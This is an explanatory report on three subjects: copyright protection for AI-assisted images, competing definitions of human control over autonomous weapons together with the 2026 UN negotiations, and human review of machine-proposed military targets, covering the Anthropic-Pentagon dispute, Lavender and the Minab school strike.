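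Many image generators now let users edit one region at a time. In the U.S. Copyright Office's Midjourney example, the user asks for a lithograph of a meadow trail, picks one of the results, marks part of it with a freehand tool, and asks for a stream. The software offers several versions, and the user picks one and can then repeat the process on another part of the picture. The Office accepts that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control which elements appear and where. The result is copyrightable if those decisions are creative enough.

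In January 2025, the same month as that report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. The artist had generated an image with Stable Diffusion, then repeatedly edited different regions to build the final picture. The Office first refused to register it, but reversed its decision after the applicant argued that this work amounted to selection, coordination and arrangement. Ladhani describes it as the first registration of an image made entirely from AI-generated material.

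The Office's letter, which Blaszczyk quotes, refers to human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". The Office did not treat the artist as the author of the individual fragments. The picture therefore has much the same protection as a page of *Zarya*, except that the arranged parts are regions of one image rather than comic panels. Copying the whole picture would infringe the copyright, but copying a single fragment might not.

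It is less clear how much of the editing a person has to do by hand. Ladhani argues that manual changes support registration, but that just telling the model to make them probably would not. That is hard to reconcile with the Midjourney example, in which the user marks the place and the model draws everything that goes there. The user contributes the decision about what goes where. It is not obvious why marking the trail with a cursor should count for more than identifying it in a sentence, as users of newer models can.

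### Disclaiming the machine's part

Copyright applies to each contribution separately, so the U.S. Copyright Office does not have to decide whether a work as a whole is human enough. The applicant claims the human elements and disclaims the AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it. In its brief against Allen, the Office compares this to a new edition of a novel whose copyright has expired. The publisher can register a new introduction and illustrations but must leave the novel out of the claim. Application forms already asked for the "new matter" in a work in 1909.

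The disclaimer can be very short, and applicants do not have to list their tools or work out what percentage came from each. They must be honest, though, because courts presume that the facts on a registration certificate are correct. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created.

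Allen called the requirement "troubling". A registration limited to his own edits would have protected very little of the prize-winning picture because, as the U.S. Copyright Office points out, its subjects, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical to those in the Midjourney image.

Such short disclaimers also leave the public poorly informed. Blaszczyk searched registrations from March 2023 to April 2025 and found 2,072 entries whose description of excluded material included "artificial intelligence". In one registration Blaszczyk cites, for a self-help book for teenagers, the applicant claimed "text" and excluded "text generated by artificial intelligence". Nobody can tell from that record which sentences are free to copy. The Office also relies on applicants to disclose that they used AI, and its economists have acknowledged that applicants have no incentive to do so.

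### Adoption and the clap of thunder

Allen argues that an artist can select an outcome that was entirely outside the artist's control and "adopt" it. He does not claim that his prompts specified everything in his picture. He takes the word "adopt" from *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about mezzotints, which are prints from engraved metal plates. The engravers had reproduced old paintings that were no longer in copyright, and the defendant argued that the prints were mere copies. The federal appeals court in New York held that the prints differed enough from the paintings to have their own copyright.

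The court added that the differences could even be accidental, caused by an engraver's bad eyesight or a clap of thunder that jolts the engraver's hand. After producing such a variation, "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it".

The remark was not necessary to the decision, because there was evidence that the engravers had not meant to imitate the paintings exactly. Blaszczyk found only two later cases that quoted it, both unreported. One court distinguished it and the other had reservations about applying it.

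The government argues that people can adopt their own accidents, but not someone else's expression. The engraver startled by thunder still makes the mark by hand, whereas Midjourney generated Allen's whole image. The U.S. Copyright Office compares Allen to the builder in *M.G.B. Homes*, who approved a draftsman's plans, and to a man who planted a wildflower garden in Chicago, which a court denied copyright in 2011 because the garden owed its form to nature. In the Office's view, a person who supplies ideas, delegates the work and approves the result is not an author.

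#### The shell on the beach

Allen concedes in a footnote that selecting a shell at the beach may not make a person its owner. The government treats this as an admission that choosing is not authorship. The comparison is a little unfair to Allen, because the shell already existed, while his picture would not exist if he had not asked for it. But asking for a picture is not enough to make him its author, since a client who orders a painting also causes it to exist.

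The U.S. Copyright Office cites Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argue that treating adoption as authorship would give copyright to the wrong person. If someone could become an author by accepting a finished work instead of helping to make it, they say, that person would in effect own an idea. Law professor Daniel Gervais gives the example of a customer who goes into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The customer did not make the painting, even though it matches their idea.

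#### One frame out of hundreds

A photographer who takes hundreds of frames and keeps one normally owns the copyright in all of them, because each frame already reflects a choice of angle, position and exposure. That copyright exists before the photographer chooses which frame to keep, so the comparison helps Allen less than it seems to. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly recognizes copyright in photographs of wild animals taken by a stationary camera, because the photographer decided where to put the camera and how to set it.

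If Allen was the author of the image he kept, he must also have been the author of many he rejected. He would have to show his authorship from the prompts and settings he used before the images appeared. Accepting one afterwards cannot make up for a lack of control over how it was made.

#### When there is no other author

Allen's position is stronger on another point, because Midjourney is not an author in law and so he is not taking authorship away from anyone. A comparable case, *Penguin Books v. New Christian Church of Full Endeavor* (2000), concerned a text that Jesus had supposedly dictated to a human medium. Blaszczyk reports that the judge was willing to treat the text as the medium's original work because dictation from a non-human source "should not be a bar to copyright".

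That is the closest support for adoption in these cases, but it is limited because the judge also found that people had at least some input into the text's form and content, and because a New York trial court's ruling does not bind the Colorado court. Whether someone who approves a machine's work should be held responsible for it is a separate question from whether that person owns it.

### Is the threshold too low or too high?

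Blaszczyk argues that the law's commitment to human authorship is mostly rhetoric. A few choices about arrangement, or a modest edit, can turn unprotected output into a work the Copyright Office will register. Even the appeals court that ruled against Thaler stressed that people can still protect works they make with AI. The law can also treat a company as the author of what its employees create. Blaszczyk believes that officials and judges praise human creativity to restore public faith in a copyright system that mainly benefits corporations.

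The registrations support the claim that the threshold is low, but the copyright a person gets may not be valuable. The difference between partial and full protection may be small for a comic or a film. Blaszczyk notes that even Ginsburg, who defends the human authorship requirement, thinks the lack of protection for the separate parts of a compilation probably matters little. The difference matters much more for a single picture, which is presumably why Allen went to court when he could have signed a short disclaimer.

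The legal scholar Danny Friedmann makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Office expects AI users to have a fully formed conception of the work and total control over its creation, which it often does not expect of painters or photographers. This overstates the Office's position, since the Office accepts that authors may get results they did not foresee. Still, both critics have a point, because they look at different cases. Blaszczyk's examples mostly involve people who arranged or edited AI output, for whom the threshold is low, while Friedmann concentrates on AI-generated images that the Office refused to protect.

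Friedmann would openly adopt two standards, one for human works and another for AI-assisted ones. Friedmann would also have AI companies give the Office a database of what their models generate, so that examiners could compare an application with the original output and rely less on applicants' honesty. Until such a database exists, Friedmann wants a moratorium on protection for AI-generated products.

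Examiners can easily judge who controlled the details of a work that is entirely human or entirely automatic, but not of the many works in between. Guan would keep the legal threshold but have examiners look for the human contribution in four places instead.

| Where to look | What the person did | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | Made a specific plan that is visible in the finished work | Dated storyboards or character designs |
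| Orchestration | Steered the model by a repeatable procedure | Fixed seeds, outlines that hold a pose, logs of settings |
| Curation | Selected and arranged outputs | Selection notes and layout files |
| Inscription | Edited or combined outputs | Layered files, images from before and after |

Under this test, Kashtanova would still own the text and layout of *Zarya*, and could have claimed more with character designs or records of edits to the pictures. Allen would still lose on his 624 prompts, because Guan does not count repeated prompting alone as orchestration. He could register his Photoshop work if he documented it and it was creative enough.

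The main change would be the credit for orchestration, which could help people who steer a model closely without editing its output. Guan denies that orchestration is just control under a different name. But Guan's definition requires a procedure that "predictably imprints human-controlled features" on the picture, which is a test of control, although more precise than the Office's.

Ladhani comes closer to a graded test. An examiner would identify the nature of the human contribution, then assess its extent, then check whether it is perceptible in the work. Ladhani presents this as consistent with the Office's approach, but would let examiners consider the number of attempts when they assess extent, for which the Office gives no credit. A graded test would also have to specify what a moderate contribution earns. Under current law, a person who contributed a small but sufficiently creative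 part of a picture can own that part without showing that the picture as a whole is mostly human.

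## Human control over weapons: the competing definitions

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, governments agreed by 2019 that weapons' autonomy must be limited in some way, but not on whether this required new rules. They also disagree about what a person must do to stay in control. Some hold that a careful, informed decision to launch is enough, while others think the commander must also be able to affect what the weapon does afterwards.

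### Control before launch

Navies faced this problem before AI. In 1943, German submarines began firing torpedoes that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. The captain did not choose which ship in a convoy the torpedo would hit, and he could not call it back. But he had identified the convoy as hostile, and he chose when and in what direction to fire. The torpedo could run for only a few kilometres, so it was dangerous for only minutes. It began homing only after travelling some distance, because otherwise it might have homed in on the submarine that fired it.

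A naval mine also attacks without a further human decision, but the person who laid it loses control as time passes. An officer who mines an enemy harbour may know which ships use it that week, but a month later a hospital ship may touch the same mine. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 addressed this danger by requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose, and torpedoes if they missed. These rules keep the weapon's effects close to what its user knew when releasing it, without requiring anyone to approve an explosion.

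Modern proposals use the same kinds of limits, restricting the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) calls confinement in time and space "boxed autonomy". It warns that such confinement may help a commander contain a weapon's harmful effects but does not make the weapon more predictable. For example, a drone restricted to one valley for twenty minutes may still mistake a tractor for a tank, but the restriction limits where and when it can do so.

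A human on the loop can also supervise the weapon while it operates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says the operator needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a communication link or physical controls for doing so (ICRC, 2019). The submarine captain had no such link. An air defence crew may have a link but only a few seconds to intervene, so most of their control comes from the limits they set before the attack begins.

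### Four definitions

#### Article 36: meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In an April 2013 paper, Article 36 said the government should explain what this meant, and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". An attack can include many shots, so this wording does not require a person to approve each one, but it does not allow a single decision to cover a whole campaign.

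Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the reasoning in a 2016 paper, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*. He started from two cases that he expected most people to reject: a machine that applies force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second case.

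Moyes then listed the requirements for control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the place where the weapon will operate. A person must exercise judgement and act in time, and it must be possible to intervene later. Someone must be accountable for the result.

The information requirement is hard to meet because the user gives the weapon a target profile, such as the heat and shape of a tank, and it attacks whatever matches. As Article 36 (2024) points out, the user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The group also supported a draft that treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". Without that wording, a government could add a token button and claim that its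 weapon was not autonomous.

#### Horowitz and Scharre: an informed decision

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence researchers, proposed a less demanding definition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained the operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

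This definition does not require the operator to be able to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition of control that soldiers have rarely or never met in war does little to show what autonomy changes. Bomber crews in the Second World War could not recall a bomb once they had dropped it, and they often missed the target by a wide margin. If those crews had meaningful control, the ability to intervene after launch cannot be essential to it.

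The argument shows that a person can have control without being able to recall a weapon, but it applies less well to a weapon that searches for its target. A falling bomb does not search and reaches the ground in under a minute, while a drone that circles for six hours may encounter people and vehicles that were not there when the operator made the decision. The same informed decision therefore gives the operator less control over the drone than over the bomb, unless the operator also limits where and how long the drone can operate.

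#### The US directive: appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense avoids the word "control" in its main rule. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained the choice in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It argued that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment when reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes the weapon recommends.

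That operator is almost the same as the button-presser in Moyes's paper. The American government and the campaigners thus agree that nominal sign-off is not enough. Article 36 concludes that the person needs more control over the attack, while the United States concludes that the person needs to exercise real judgment. In the American view, that judgment may happen entirely before the launch, and the appropriate amount varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

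The directive requires engineers to test the system under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright.

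#### The Red Cross: limits and two prohibitions

The ICRC has relied less on a general phrase than on a list of specific rules. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict their use to situations where civilians are absent, and require people to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

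The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons for two of these rules. It would allow autonomous attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is still a military object an hour later, but a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may have gone back to carrying passengers, and a weapon programmed in the morning to attack the bus could kill them in the afternoon.

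The proposed ban on targeting people rests on a similar concern about changing facts. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes a protected person at once, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words that the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses to define them.

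| Definition | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2016) | Understand the technology, the intended outcome and the context | Be able to intervene in time |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Make an informed decision; test the weapon; train the operator | No general duty to be able to intervene |
| US directive | Exercise appropriate judgment; test the weapon; obtain senior review where required | The weapon breaks off or asks for input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area |
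| ICRC | Limit targets, duration, area and scale; never target people | Supervise, intervene and switch off in time |

A homing torpedo fired at an identified convoy could meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition, and it comes close to satisfying the US directive because its short range limits the attack. It would be less likely to meet the other two definitions, since nobody can intervene once it is in the water. A drone that hunts individual fighters would violate the ICRC's ban even if an expert operator watched it continuously.

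### The UN text of September 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). From 2024 to 2026, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and kept revising a "rolling text". The group decides by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a text.

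Early versions used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". A November 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The draft still required such control in January 2026 but no longer made clear that weapons without it were illegal, as the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The organisation would accept either phrase because it considered the substance more important.

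The July 2026 draft was fairly specific. It prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what the paragraph on human control contained:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use is lawful and ethical
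- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

#### Whose control?

At the experts' last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and delegates debated the change for much of an afternoon. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows why the order mattered to them.

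Israel supported the new word order because readers could take the old phrase to require continuous human control of the weapon. In its view, people can exercise judgment by designing and configuring the weapon and planning the mission. The United Kingdom also preferred the new wording, and argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that keep an armed force within the law. Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is "human", someone might read the text as allowing a machine to control itself. Its delegate said the control is also human because people set the area, the duration and the target profile.

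Very few delegations asked for a person to steer the weapon throughout. Norway, which wanted a strong text, accepted that control can be indirect. The ICRC also said that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them, but do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. A captain who fires a short-range torpedo can control its effects in this way without intervening after launch.

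#### Is a decision before launch enough?

A more important disagreement was over a proposed sentence that would let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. Norway warned that readers could take this to mean a decision before activation is always enough. The laws of war require constant care to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

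Pakistan was also concerned that a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, regardless of how much power it had to restrain the weapon. The decision would then replace control. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Similarly, a manager who signs an AI-drafted letter achieves little by reading it carefully if the system has already sent it.

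Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, and that it seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that the proposal did not demand constant control, but that if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

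Norway's reading answers most of Singapore's objection. Nobody can reconsider an interception that lasts four seconds, but the crew can switch the system off when an airliner is due to enter the area. For a weapon that searches for hours, the same rule would require either a communication link or limits tight enough that reassessment is unlikely to be necessary. Israel still opposed the chair's sentence because it feared that even one human determination for each use was too much to require, since people may have built the necessary safeguards into the weapon earlier.

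Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures were duties or options. Israel saw them as tools that may help in some situations, and said that South Korea and the United States shared this understanding. The ICRC regarded the measures as a minimum. Norway and Nigeria wanted to restore the limit on the number of attacks, which the chair had removed from his latest proposal. Norway's reason was that the weapon would need a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks.

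#### What the group adopted

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and lists measures for exercising them. People must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The text also contains provisions on responsibility.

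The text defines these weapons by their capabilities rather than their makers' intentions. In another United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between planners who have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and planners who have only given the weapon a category to search for. A weapon that chooses its targets within a category counts as autonomous. On that reading, a torpedo fired at an identified convoy would probably fall outside the definition, while a mine that attacks any ship of a certain type could fall within it.

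To reach consensus, the chair, In den Bosch, gave up some earlier provisions. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) had included a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. According to a third United Nations transcript, the chair removed that paragraph in the final week because some governments thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. Austria later said that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

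Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the words "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and do not require constant direct control.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states then had to decide what to do with the experts' draft. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the Review Conference in November, the coalition counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

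On 21 November, the conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The legal news service JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia holds that existing law covers these weapons and that autonomy may reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control. Under this approach, Russia alone would define the control its commanders had to keep.

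Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. It had endorsed the July draft as a strong enough basis for negotiations, even though the draft left out the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people and its proposed restriction to military objectives by nature. In December it renewed its call for a ban on targeting people in a blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the two-year mandate a significant step forward. The mandate commits the experts to drafting an instrument,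 which their previous mandate did not, but a state that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, while diplomats were arguing over what states may do, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic, whose model Claude it was already using, allow every lawful use of its technology. Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

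In a statement of 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He also said that the weapons needed proper oversight, and offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. His objection was closer to the requirement for predictable and tested technology in several of the definitions than to the ICRC's view that some targets should always be off limits.

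The department replied that it did not want to build autonomous weapons without human involvement, and that no company should dictate its operational decisions. The dispute was therefore largely about who sets the limit. Under the department's terms, the limit would be the law and its own policy. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the department can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's terms would have kept the exception in force until the company agreed to drop it.

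On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed lawsuits in March challenging the government's retaliation, but it did not ask a court to define human control over weapons.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the same time but accepted a different limit. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The effect of this limit depends on the policy, and the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. The clause adds little if the department concludes that its rules do not require control in a particular case.

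The department had a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A supplier also cannot see most of the facts a commander relies on. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product fails. The ICRC's solution would avoid the choice between department and supplier, because an international ban would bind the department whatever the supplier allowed.

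### Is "meaningful" too vague to bind anyone?

Critics of "meaningful human control" object that every government can call its own practice meaningful. The law professor Rebecca Crootof observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase was widely supported partly because it was imprecise. Its defenders see the imprecision as an advantage because governments that would have rejected a precise rule were willing to discuss a vague one.

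A rule can bind people even if its wording is vague. No treaty defines how many civilian deaths are "excessive", but commanders and military lawyers still apply the rule against excessive harm to civilians, and some attacks clearly break it. "Meaningful human control" likewise clearly excludes a person pressing a button without understanding why. The United States and Article 36 both reject that arrangement, and in September Bangladesh and Nigeria warned against merely procedural or nominal involvement. Panama told the experts that, after ten years of discussion, human control was neither new nor vague.

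Panama's claim is too strong. The states agree about the person who merely presses a button, but they still disagree about the commander who launches a weapon after careful thought and can then do nothing more. The commander's case matters more for a treaty because many autonomous weapons will operate that way. Still, the delegates spent an afternoon on the order of "control" and "human judgment", presumably because they thought the words could have legal effect.

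The defenders are right that flexible wording helped to produce an agreed text, although the experts eventually agreed on words other than "meaningful human control". But it also let Turkey accept the phrase while declaring that it changed nothing, and it lets Russia endorse human control while leaving each state to decide what forms that control takes. The more precise rules, which an inspector could check without deciding what "meaningful" means, had less success. The ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature were already missing from the July draft.

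Even the practical measures set no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC noted in September. Two armies could both say that they limit a weapon's duration, one to twenty minutes and the other to six months. No single number would suit both a torpedo and an air defence battery, but the experts who begin drafting in 2027 could let a weapon search only for as long as the facts behind the commander's decision to launch it are likely to remain true. That might be a few minutes in a busy port and several hours in an empty stretch of ocean.

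## Human approval of targets proposed by machines

The UN experts' text deals with weapons that select their own targets after launch. In the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, much of the use of software has come before launch, to propose targets that people then approve. A cruise missile fired at coordinates an officer has approved is not an autonomous weapon in the experts' sense. A person approves each strike, but how much control this gives them depends on what they can see and how much time they have to look.

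### From sensor data to strike

American forces use the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, Air Force Times reports. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its functions at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's summary in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts attack plans, including the choice of munitions.

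The human steps in approving a target predate the software. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns a particular agency to update each entry. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
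|---|---|---|
| Describing the site | Stores the entry and the images | An analyst studies the images and records what the building is |
| Nominating | Suggests targets, coordinates and priorities | Staff decide which targets to put forward |
| Legal review | Supplies the file | Advisers judge whether the target, as described, is lawful |
| Approval | Shows the target on a dashboard | The commander accepts or refuses it |
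| Strike | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a plan | A crew fires at the coordinates |
| Assessment | Helps to evaluate the damage | Analysts compare what the weapon hit with what it was meant to hit |

Only the analyst who describes a site has to look closely at the building before a strike. Everyone after that can work from the description. If the description identifies a school as part of a naval base, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still clear an attack on the school. A second or third approver adds little protection unless one of them looks at a recent image.

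Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, stated the formal rule in March 2026: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that the law requires more than a human decision, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An army can therefore follow Cooper's rule in every strike and still break the law if it approves targets without that verification.

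### Lavender

The best-known account of such approval in practice is *'Lavender'*, an investigation the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described to him a system called Lavender, which rated residents of Gaza by how closely their behaviour, such as their phone use, resembled that of known militants. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

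The officers said the army allowed wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, because the armed groups' fighters are men. It could not catch the other mistakes the officers described, such as marking police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, or a man with the same name as a militant. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army reviewed in this way or attacked.

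The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people soldiers may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This reply mostly concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second check was without the army's logs.

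### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and the month's figure of about 430 a day is one every 200 seconds. These rates measure attacks, not how long anyone spent reviewing a target. If one commander had personally approved all 1,000 targets during that first day, he could have spent at most 86 seconds on each, on average. If 100 analysts had shared the work and each put in twelve hours, they would have had 72 minutes per target.

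Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war. The Israeli army said the two militaries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If the true figure was 5,000 hours, that would average five hours for each of the first 1,000 targets, or 34 minutes for each of the roughly 8,900 that, by the Washington Post's figures, the two militaries had hit by 11 March. The speed of the campaign therefore doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully or hardly at all.

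Cooper said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but he was talking about sifting data, and a faster search could in principle leave people more time to judge the results. The Decoder reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is close to the number of targets struck. Commanders may still not have approved every suggestion, because some of the targets they struck may have come from older plans.

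Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. This is an informed judgment, not a measurement, but it is more relevant than the 86 seconds because it concerns the time reviewers had.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

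#### What is established

The public evidence points clearly to the United States. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval compound beside the school, and Just Security, a legal website, notes that no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks. Israel said it had no part in the strike.

Anyone who looked could also have recognised the school. The building had once belonged to the naval base, but satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show a wall separating it from the base since 2015, its own entrance by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school had its own website.

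The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the strike by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. The accounts of what went wrong therefore come from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. Lawmakers say an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, and in May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither released any findings nor directly accepted blame.

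#### What officials told the press

By March, officials were already attributing the strike to outdated target data. The fullest account of the days before it comes from three people who spoke to CNN, summarized by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). They said Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the entries that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries remained unchecked, and the entry that led to the strike on the school relied on intelligence about ten years old.

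Two military databases carried warnings that staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to prepare the targets.

A second set of leaks, in September, came from officials familiar with the investigation. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as the causes. ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, explains how these combined. An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Some CENTCOM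 staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

The July sources blame commanders for ignoring warnings, and the September sources blame staff for relying on software to produce them. Both could be right. If the warnings covered Iranian entries in general, as the Xinhua summary suggests, they did not identify which of several thousand entries was wrong. Staff might then have dismissed the general warning and trusted Maven to pick out the serious cases, which is close to automation bias. However, a general warning still gives a commander a reason to delay an attack on a fixed building, since the building will not move while an analyst checks it.

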